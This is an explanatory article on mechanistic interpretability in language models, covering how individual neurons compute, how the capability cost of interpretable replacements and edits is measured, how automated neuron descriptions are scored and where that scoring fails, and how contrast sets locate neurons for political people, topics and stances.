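# Linking Neurons to Concepts Without Degrading a Neural Network's Capability

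## What a neuron computes, and four meanings of "no loss of capability"

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training process automatically adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on examples, which leaves its developers with a working system but no account of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can take a network apart and work out what each part does, or they can start from a concept, such as politics or Colorado, and look for the part that corresponds to it.

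The neuron is usually the smallest part that either approach considers. If researchers knew which neurons stand for which concepts, they could monitor a network more closely and change particular behaviours. They would also like the network to perform as well as it did before. How hard that is depends on what they do to the network.

Most of this research now concerns language models that use a design called the transformer. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In the small transformer that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, this list has 768 entries. That model has four layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions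 to later ones. The MLP then processes each position separately and contains the neurons, 3,072 per layer.

Both parts add their results to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as a sum in which the stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the attention and MLP outputs. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into next-token probabilities.

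### The formula for one neuron

The commonest kind of neuron in current language models is the SwiGLU neuron, which *Prox* (2026) lists in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each one has three fixed lists of weights, which training sets: a gate vector, an up vector and an output vector. If x is the residual stream at one position, rescaled to a standard size, then

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

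amount added to the residual stream = activation × output vector

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is large and positive when x points the same way as the weight vector, and negative when x points the opposite way. SiLU is a fixed function, SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Its output is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

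Suppose gate · x is 2 and up · x is 1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76 × 1.5, or 2.64. If the first three entries of the output vector are 0.5, −1 and 0, the neuron adds 1.32, −2.64 and 0 to the corresponding entries of the residual stream. If up · x were −1.5 instead, the activation would be about −2.64, and the neuron would subtract the same vector that it added before.

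Because the SiLU curve dips below zero, a neuron can also fire positively when its gate and up values are both negative. With a gate value of −1 and an up value of −3, SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, and −0.27 × −3 is about +0.81. This only works while the gate value is mildly negative. At a gate value of −6 and the same up value, the activation is about 0.04, so the gate is effectively shut.

Both unusual cases occur in real models. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) studied a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds to the word "again". When its gate and up values were both positive, they found no pattern in the texts that made it fire. When both were negative, which happened at about 17% of positions, the strongest activations came where "again" was the next word or a plausible one, for example after "once". A negative activation can also carry the meaning.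 In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron does this by subtracting its output vector, so looking only at its positive activations would give the wrong idea of what it does.

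### Neurons and directions

There is a mathematical reason to inspect neurons one at a time. Much of what a transformer does is linear, meaning that it multiplies by weights and adds. Linear steps have no preferred axes. An engineer could mix the entries of the residual stream together, undo the mixing in the weights that use them, and get essentially the same model, so there is no special reason to expect any single entry to mean something.

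SiLU removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron's gate value separately. SiLU(2) + SiLU(−2) is about 1.52, while SiLU(2 − 2) is 0, so mixing two neurons before SiLU gives a different result from mixing them after it. The neurons therefore form what researchers call a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture picks out. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. The sets they found among neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those among the entries of the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. They offer the privileged basis as the likely explanation.

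A privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. The combination might begin with 0.6 times one neuron's activation, plus 0.5 times a second's, minus 0.3 times a third's. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. A layer of 3,072 neurons has an unlimited number of directions, so someone has to search for the meaningful ones, usually by training another tool, whereas the neurons come with the network. Many researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons.

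The two ideas also overlap, because each neuron's output vector is a direction in the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as a push along a fixed direction, switched on by the context. On the input side, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a strongly active neuron responds to roughly one direction when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. When the gate value g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product of g and the up value u, which equals ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]. Large positive activations therefore depend on the sum of the gate and up vectors, and large negative ones on their difference. Since the gate and up vectors are nearly at right angles, so are their sum and difference, and Shabalin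 and Piotrowski count every neuron as two features. If a neuron has two unrelated labels, each may describe one sign of its activation.

### Reading, replacing, editing and training

Methods that only observe a network cannot reduce its capability. For *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded when each neuron fired, which left the model unchanged. "No loss of capability" is true of such work, but it isn't evidence that the method is good. The only doubt is whether the descriptions of the neurons are right. A tool that listed only the largest positive and negative activations would also have left the model unharmed, but it would have missed the "again" pattern.

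Some methods replace a network's activations with an approximation that people find easier to read. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set. To test it, researchers run the model on the rewritten activations and measure how much worse its predictions get. This drop, the substitution loss, shows how much of the model's computation the readable version leaves out. Nobody has to deploy the degraded version, since the original still exists.

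Which method looks better also depends on whether researchers compare the layer's output or the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders, which are networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer using a few features at a time, against a version of the layer that kept only its strongest neurons and passed the result through a small trained correction. The transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately, but the pruned layer kept the model's predictions closer to the original.

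Editing changes the model that people will use. An engineer may set certain activations to zero (ablation) or push them up or down while the model runs (steering). The aim is to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone, so a fair test measures both whether the intended behaviour changed and what happened to everything else. The editing cost is the damage to everything else. A low substitution cost doesn't guarantee a low editing cost, because a description can be accurate on ordinary activations and still mislead once someone forces those activations to values the model rarely produces.

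The last option is to train a network that is readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. For simple tasks, the set of parts that performed the task was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, for both training and use, than ordinary models of similar ability. The readable model therefore loses no capability if computing power is unlimited, but it falls far behind an ordinary model when both get the same fixed amount.

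### Measuring what a model has lost

The standard measure is loss. For each token in a test text, the model is penalized by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss is the average penalty over the text, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.71 is a perplexity of about 15, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

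Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. It is easier to relate to real uses, but it is coarse. If a model's probability for the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the penalty on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy stays the same.

Average loss has the opposite weakness, because it can hide damage to a single ability. If an edit ruins a skill that matters for only one token in a thousand, and raises the loss on those tokens by 3, the average loss rises by only 0.003. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, setting only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity to zero in a small group of neurons raised perplexity substantially and made the model much worse on grammar tests. A comparison edit to many more neurons outside the group, matched to have the same effect on perplexity, left grammar largely intact but did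 more harm on benchmarks that don't test grammar. Anyone who claims that an edit does little damage should therefore report a range of benchmarks as well as the loss.

A loss figure is also hard to judge on its own. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a rise from 2.71 to 2.84 is large. Researchers used to compare the damage with the worst case, in which they set the activations in question to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the zeroed model has a loss of 12, and the readable replacement has a loss of 2.18. The replacement has then "recovered" 98.2% of the difference, but the score is this high mostly because zeroing does so much damage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported the same score for GPT-4 running on the output of a large sparse autoencoder. It also reported that 10% of GPT-4's training computation would be enough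 to produce a model with the same loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same idea to their small transformer. They split its weights into thousands of simple pieces and ran the model on different selections of them. For each version, they found the point in the original training run when the model had performed equally well.

| Version of the model | Loss | Rise in loss | Perplexity | Share of training compute for the same loss |
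|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | – | 15.0 | 100% |
| All the pieces together | 2.72 | 0.4% | 15.2 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 4.8% | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only the pieces rated most important | 3.02 | 11.4% | 20.5 | 8% |

A rise of under 5% in the loss cancels nearly three quarters of the training, because training brings large improvements early and ever smaller ones later. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) models the loss as proportional to compute raised to the power −0.054. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only 3.7%, and ten times the compute lowers it by only 12%. Conversely, a 1% rise in loss is equivalent to giving up about 17% of the compute.

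Later formulas add a floor. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) the loss has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to data. E stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of training removes. A percentage of the total loss therefore understates the damage. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a rise of 2.9% uses up 19% of everything that training could still affect.

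These conversions are rough. For the rise from 2.71 to 2.84, the 2020 formula gives 42% of the compute, while Bushnaq and colleagues got 27% from their model's own training curve. They also warn that comparing two models this way assumes developers trained both about equally efficiently.

Even so, the conversion changes how some headline results look. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model. The loss rose by 2.9%, so they described the effect on the model's capabilities as modest. By the 2020 formula, that rise is equivalent to about 40% of the training compute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) also points out that the 2.9% figure comes from a single model and that the test left one always-active part of each MLP layer untouched.

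## Describing a neuron by what makes it fire

A common way to find out what a neuron stands for is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. For a language model, researchers run a large body of text (a corpus) through the network and record each neuron's activation at every token. They select the passages with the highest activations, called the neuron's top-activating examples, and write a short description of what these have in common. Then they check the description on passages they haven't used yet.

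Tigges and colleagues cite two 2017 papers among the early work that found neurons closely aligned with recognizable concepts. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network, without sentiment labels, to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. In *Network Dissection*, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues studied image networks using pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and textures. They measured how much the regions where a unit fired most strongly overlapped with these outlines. If a unit's regions overlapped enough with the outlines of lamps, it counted as a lamp detector. This method can only find concepts that people have already labeled in the pictures. Looking at the examples that activate a unit most strongly requires no such labels, but someone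 has to interpret the examples.

### The choice of texts

A description based on one corpus may not fit another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, an early transformer from Google, and looked at the ten sentences from each source that most activated a unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. Those from novels described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket.

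Two annotators looked at 25 sets of top sentences for randomly chosen units, and both found a pattern in 20 of them, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Someone who had seen only one of the four sources would therefore have felt sure what a unit responded to, but across all four, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the problem partly to how narrow each source is. BERT represents the four sources in separate regions of its activation space, and within a region it places sentences with similar content close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction in one region therefore tend to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents elsewhere. The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for single units.

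The units in this experiment were entries of BERT's final-layer output, which have no privileged basis, not neurons inside an MLP layer. The experiment doesn't show how badly MLP neurons suffer from the same problem, but the advice to use several datasets applies to them too. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later paper on MLP neurons, followed this advice in part. It drew on The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of them. The paper notes that a neuron that fires most in only one kind of text could still mislead.

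### Strong and weak activations

Even in a varied corpus, the top-activating examples show only a tiny part of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts.

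In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, sees more continuity between strong and weak activations. Cammarata's examples are a Donald Trump neuron that fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron that fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. If these cases are typical, a description based on the top examples is roughly right but too narrow.

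Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, report that neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence on later computation when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This need not contradict Oikarinen and Weng, because most of the influence could come from activations that are in the top 3% but outside the passages used to describe a neuron. A person or model writing a description usually sees between five and twenty passages, while the top 3% of activations in a corpus of 10 billion tokens would cover 300 million tokens.

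### One model describes, another predicts

A person can read the examples for a few hundred neurons, but language models have hundreds of thousands. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-4. The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model that has 307,200 of them. For each neuron, the procedure went as follows:

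1. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and kept the five with the neuron's highest activations.
2. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each next to its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description.
3. GPT-4 then received the description and ten other excerpts without their activations, and predicted the activation at each token. The prediction was an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gave to each. If it gave 50% to 8 and 50% to 10, the prediction was 9.
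4. The researchers scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means no such relationship. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 have a correlation of 0.97 with them. Wrongly predicting 10 for the second token as well lowers the correlation to 0.53.

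Most descriptions scored badly, and the average score was about 0.15. In its announcement of the work, which has the same title, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and called most of them "not very interesting". Cammarata, who started the project, later wrote that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A score may be low because the neuron has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 missed the meaning, or because GPT-4 found the meaning but predicted badly from it. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so the method was responsible for at least some of the low scores.

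Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them. *NeuronScope* (2026) develops this idea with AI agents that repeatedly revise the description of a neuron with several meanings. On three open models, the revised descriptions had higher correlations than descriptions written in a single pass.

High scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model produce 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of these (precision). Of the text on which the neurons did fire, only 50% fitted the description (recall). One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday"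 but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could score so well. Five of the ten test excerpts contained the neuron's top activations, and the other five were random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001", half of what the description covers is wrong. But if 0.1% of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of finding one among five random excerpts is only about 0.5%, so the faulty description will nearly always get a perfect score. Their own test was also strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, so weak activations that GPT-4 had never seen could lower the recall.

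### Training the describer

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, improved the method and used it to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their corpus combined a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. Since these neurons can have negative activations, the researchers collected separate examples for each sign, and the two sets were often related. For example, one neuron had its strongest negative activations in passages about the Pacific Northwest and its strongest positive ones in passages that mentioned the east coast or the eastern Sierra.

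The most effective change was to generate many descriptions of each neuron and keep the one with the best score. For one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The one that scored 0.86 listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while another vaguely mentioned technical information and official documentation. Choi and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons to improve its first attempts. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations from descriptions.

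The full set of descriptions cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. EleutherAI, another nonprofit research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Cost is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to describing every neuron in a model of this size.

One of the Transluce researchers spent six hours describing 100 neurons by hand, and could revise each description to raise its score. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. Because the predicting model had been trained on machine-written descriptions, it might have given them higher scores. The researchers therefore repeated the test using a model without that training. The automated descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34, but both averages fell substantially, which shows that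 the scores depend heavily on which model does the predicting.

These scores also mostly reflect strong activations, because 20 of the 25 test passages for each neuron were top-activating ones. Choi and colleagues found that some neurons matter to a behaviour at activation levels that their descriptions may not cover. They also found "bible" neurons firing on text unrelated to the Bible. They concluded that users need a score that measures precision, especially users who want to edit the neurons.

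### Detection and base rates

A simpler test is to predict only whether a neuron will fire in a passage. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a typical design. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on its top examples, then used the description to classify 20 new passages. The neuron fired in ten of the 20, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average accuracy was 86.6% for a model whose design allows only a few neurons to be active at once.

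Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe the neurons from the results. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes this an easy test. If a neuron responds to Colorado, nearly every random passage is about something else, so a rough idea of the topic is enough to get the answer right. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would better test whether the description is precise.

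The result also depends on how often the neuron fires in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of passages, and a description matches 95% of those passages and correctly excludes 95% of the others. Out of 10,000 passages, the neuron fires on 100, and the description matches 95 of them. It also wrongly matches 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The neuron therefore fires on only 95 of the 590 matching passages, or about 16%.

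A single accuracy figure doesn't settle how many false alarms there will be. All the imaginary descriptions in this table are 95% accurate on a test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages:

| Firing passages caught | Silent passages wrongly flagged | Real firings among flagged passages, if the neuron fires on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 92% | 2% | 32% |
| 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 9% |

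Researchers have a good reason to use equal numbers, since on ordinary text a description that never predicted firing would be 99% accurate for this neuron. But equal numbers make it hard to notice that a description is too broad. If a perfect description is widened to cover 2% of all passages instead of 1%, half of the passages it flags are false alarms, yet its accuracy on the balanced test falls only from 100% to about 99.5%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) applied two simple checks to commonly used measures and found many to be similarly insensitive, with scores that did not change after massive changes to the concept labels.

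A good score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has only one meaning. In *DUNE* (2026), one neuron in a small Google Gemma model scored 0.93, although it responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another, which responded to chemical, biological and software-related passages, scored 0.79.

### Simulated activations and written text

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire also measured how much errors in a description affect the model's predictions. They first ablated a neuron and recorded how much worse the predictions became. A judge model then used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The simulated activations recovered 73% of the restorable damage, where 0% would mean that the simulation was no better than ablating the neuron.

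The percentage is a share of the restorable damage, meaning the most that can be repaired. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of this is restorable. A score of 73% would then mean a recovery of about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

This test improves on correlation by giving more weight to errors at tokens where the model relies on the neuron. But it provides little information about weak activations, and it measures the damage from removing a single neuron. Errors could add up if researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulations at once, so the 73% figure doesn't show how well a model would run on descriptions alone.

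In the last of these tests, a model used the descriptions to write new text. Tigges and colleagues report that this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. That is a demanding baseline, although ordinary writing seldom concentrates on one neuron's subject as heavily as text written for the purpose. The result is good evidence that a description identifies something that strongly drives the neuron, but much weaker evidence that the description is complete. If a neuron had two unrelated meanings, a model given only one of them could still write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in the corpus.

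testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used for these results, because a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations nobody has seen before. The post suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes a useful baseline, which is that a description should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. High accuracy against random text doesn't show that a description meets this baseline.

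### Firing and function

Even a perfect prediction of when a neuron fires may not reveal what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Its top-activating examples and description would be the same in either case. OpenAI also warns that a description with a high score may fail on unfamiliar text, since it only records a correlation.

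Huang and colleagues directly tested what neurons do by swapping activations between prompts. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers run the prompt again, but give one neuron the activation it had on a prompt with a different year. If that neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match the other prompt. For the neurons they tested, such swaps had little or no effect. A description alone is therefore a poor guide to which neuron to edit, though the descriptions may still be correct, because many neurons may carry the year together and changing one may not be enough.

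Sometimes the passages that activate a neuron seem unrelated until someone looks at the next word. For example, the Llama neuron promotes "John" for both the Gospel and the password cracker, but Shone and Dunlap note that its automated description from Transluce doesn't mention John. Cammarata describes a similar mistake with the Titanic neuron. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next, but the tool only examined the preceding text, so some of the activations seemed to serve unrelated purposes.

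A description of what makes a neuron fire is therefore more useful alongside information about what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap used both, together with the top-activating passages, to choose neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches based on keywords or similarity, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

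## Starting from a concept: finding neurons for politics

One way to find neurons that handle politics is to search a full set of neuron descriptions, such as the one Choi and colleagues produced for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for words like "election". This finds only neurons whose descriptions mention politics, and the descriptions mostly cover strong activations. A more direct approach is to collect texts about politics and look for neurons whose activations distinguish them from other texts.

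### Contrast sets and sparse probes

A contrast set consists of texts that contain the concept and comparison texts that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible. The comparison texts largely determine what the search finds. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a search for a neuron that detects politicians. If the data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, a neuron that fires for anything political, including "the Democratic Party", will look just as good as a neuron for politicians. If the comparison texts are random words, a neuron for people in general will also look good, because few random words refer to people.

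The researchers run the model on both groups and record every neuron's activations. The simplest way to rank the neurons is by the difference between two averages:

mean difference = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on comparison texts

The table shows two imaginary neurons and their activations on eight passages.

| | Political passages | Average | Comparison passages | Average | Mean difference |
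|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3.0, 2.6, 0.0, 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Neuron B | 9.0, 0.0, 0.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0, 2.0, 0.0, 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The mean differences are equal, but neuron A is the better detector. With a cutoff of 1, it flags three of the four political passages and none of the others, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%. Gurnee and colleagues combine the two figures into an F1 score:

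F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Neuron A scores 0.86. No cutoff gives neuron B more than 0.67, because one very high activation accounts for most of its average.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the concept is present. A k-sparse probe may use only k neurons:

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe predicts "political" when the score is above zero. With k = 1, it tests whether a single neuron is enough. Larger values of k test whether a small group does better, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples, so Gurnee and colleagues first discard most neurons by mean difference. For small k, they then use an algorithm that provably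 finds the best group among those left. For larger k, they train a probe on many neurons, keep the ones with the largest weights, and repeat.

A probe's errors are also informative. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons respond to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "senator" would rarely fire on non-political text, but it would miss most political text.

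Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In early layers, many features corresponded to combinations of neurons, each of which responded to unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, they found what seemed to be dedicated neurons for the general character of a text, such as whether it was in French. A neuron for politics as a topic would be this kind of neuron. They say their methods can't prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

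### From prediction to effect

A successful probe shows that information about politics is present in the activations. The model may not use it. To find out, researchers ablate the chosen neurons and measure

specific damage = rise in loss on political texts − rise in loss on comparison texts

If ablating ten neurons raises the loss by 0.30 on political texts and by 0.05 on other texts, the damage specific to politics is 0.25. The researchers should then repeat the test with ten random neurons from the same layers, preferably ones with similar typical activations, because removing very active neurons tends to do more harm whatever they represent.

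Some methods use ablation for the search itself. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons linked to hate speech in GPT-2 large. They averaged the model's final-layer representations of 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments into one vector and fed this vector back in as if it were a word. Then they switched off each neuron in turn and added up how much the log-probabilities of a list of hate-related words changed:

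effect of a neuron = sum over the listed words of |log p(without the neuron) − log p(with it)|

A drop in a word's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.69 to the neuron's score. Because the vector represents all 2,000 comments, the method needs one run per neuron instead of 2,000.

A political version would need a list of words such as "senator" and "ballot", so it would favour neurons that affect political vocabulary. It would also miss neurons that act through later layers, because Kavuri and colleagues convert the output of the neuron's own layer directly into word probabilities.

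### Three meanings of "a politics neuron"

A politics neuron could be one for a political person, politics as a topic, or a political stance. Each meaning needs a different contrast set.

| Meaning | Texts with the concept | Suitable comparison texts |
|---|---|---|
| A political person | Passages about Donald Trump | Passages about other politicians and other celebrities |
| Politics as a topic | Political news about all parties | Sport and business news in the same style |
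| A political stance | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers to the same questions |

The best-known neuron for a political person is in CLIP, an OpenAI vision model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes this neuron, which responds strongly to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies. It also responds to "Make America Great Again" hats and, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. It is a unit in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, so it isn't an MLP neuron of the kind found in language models.

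To measure how selective the neuron is, the researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero, with one standard deviation being a typical amount of variation across the dataset. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The researchers also compared the neuron's responses to photographs of 11 people, including Barack Obama, Ted Cruz and Steve Jobs. They searched for photographs of each person giving a speech at a microphone, which kept the setting similar and made differences in activation more likely to come from the person. The neuron tended to respond more strongly to those whom people associate more closely with Trump.

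The neuron's negative activations look political at first. Images related to black and gay rights produced strongly negative values, but the labelled set contained only four such images. The researchers therefore took the top ten Google Images results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" before checking their activations. Most of these images had activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. were consistently at −4 or below, while a picture of several black teenagers with raised fists was at −2.5.

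This could mean that the neuron measures agreement with Trump's politics. Or it may track what tends to appear with Trump online, since its most negative stimuli also included Nicki Minaj, Eminem and the video game Fortnite. The labelled images only show what makes the neuron fire, so we can't tell from them how CLIP uses it.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own and correspond to a combination of neurons. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. The training data came from 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

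### How a stance on one topic spreads to others

The most detailed search for stance neurons in language models comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They studied a side effect of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). When developers fine-tune a model on right-leaning answers about race, for example, its answers about the economy also move to the right.

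The researchers used IDEOINST, a set of about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Each question has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They did this with two Llama models (3.1-8B and 3.2-3B) and with the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5.

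Both copies then processed the same text, and the researchers compared each neuron's activations in the two:

score = √(average over the answer's tokens of (activation in right copy − activation in left copy)²)

If the activations on four tokens are 1, 0.5, 2 and 0 in the right-leaning copy and 0, 0.5, 0 and 0 in the left-leaning copy, the squared differences are 1, 0, 4 and 0. Their average is 1.25, so the score is about 1.12. Since both copies process the same words, a high score can't come from differences in the text.

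For each topic, Zhang and colleagues selected the top-scoring 5% of neurons. They called the neurons selected for all six topics general political neurons, and these made up about 4.35% of each model's neurons. The remaining 0.65% for each topic were topic-specific neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is roughly 20,000 general neurons and 3,000 topic-specific neurons per topic. The "topic-specific" label is loose because a neuron selected for five of the six topics still counts as specific to each of those five.

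About 87% of the neurons selected for any one topic were therefore selected for all six. Six random selections of 5% would have almost no neurons in common, so the overlap is not a coincidence, but it may not be political. The score doesn't adjust for a neuron's usual level of activity. A neuron whose activation rises from 30 to 31.2 on every token scores 1.2, slightly more than the neuron in the example above, although it changed by only 4%. Neurons with large activations may therefore score highly after almost any fine-tuning. Comparing copies trained on two opposing styles of cookery writing, for instance, would show how many of the same neurons are selected when the training isn't political.

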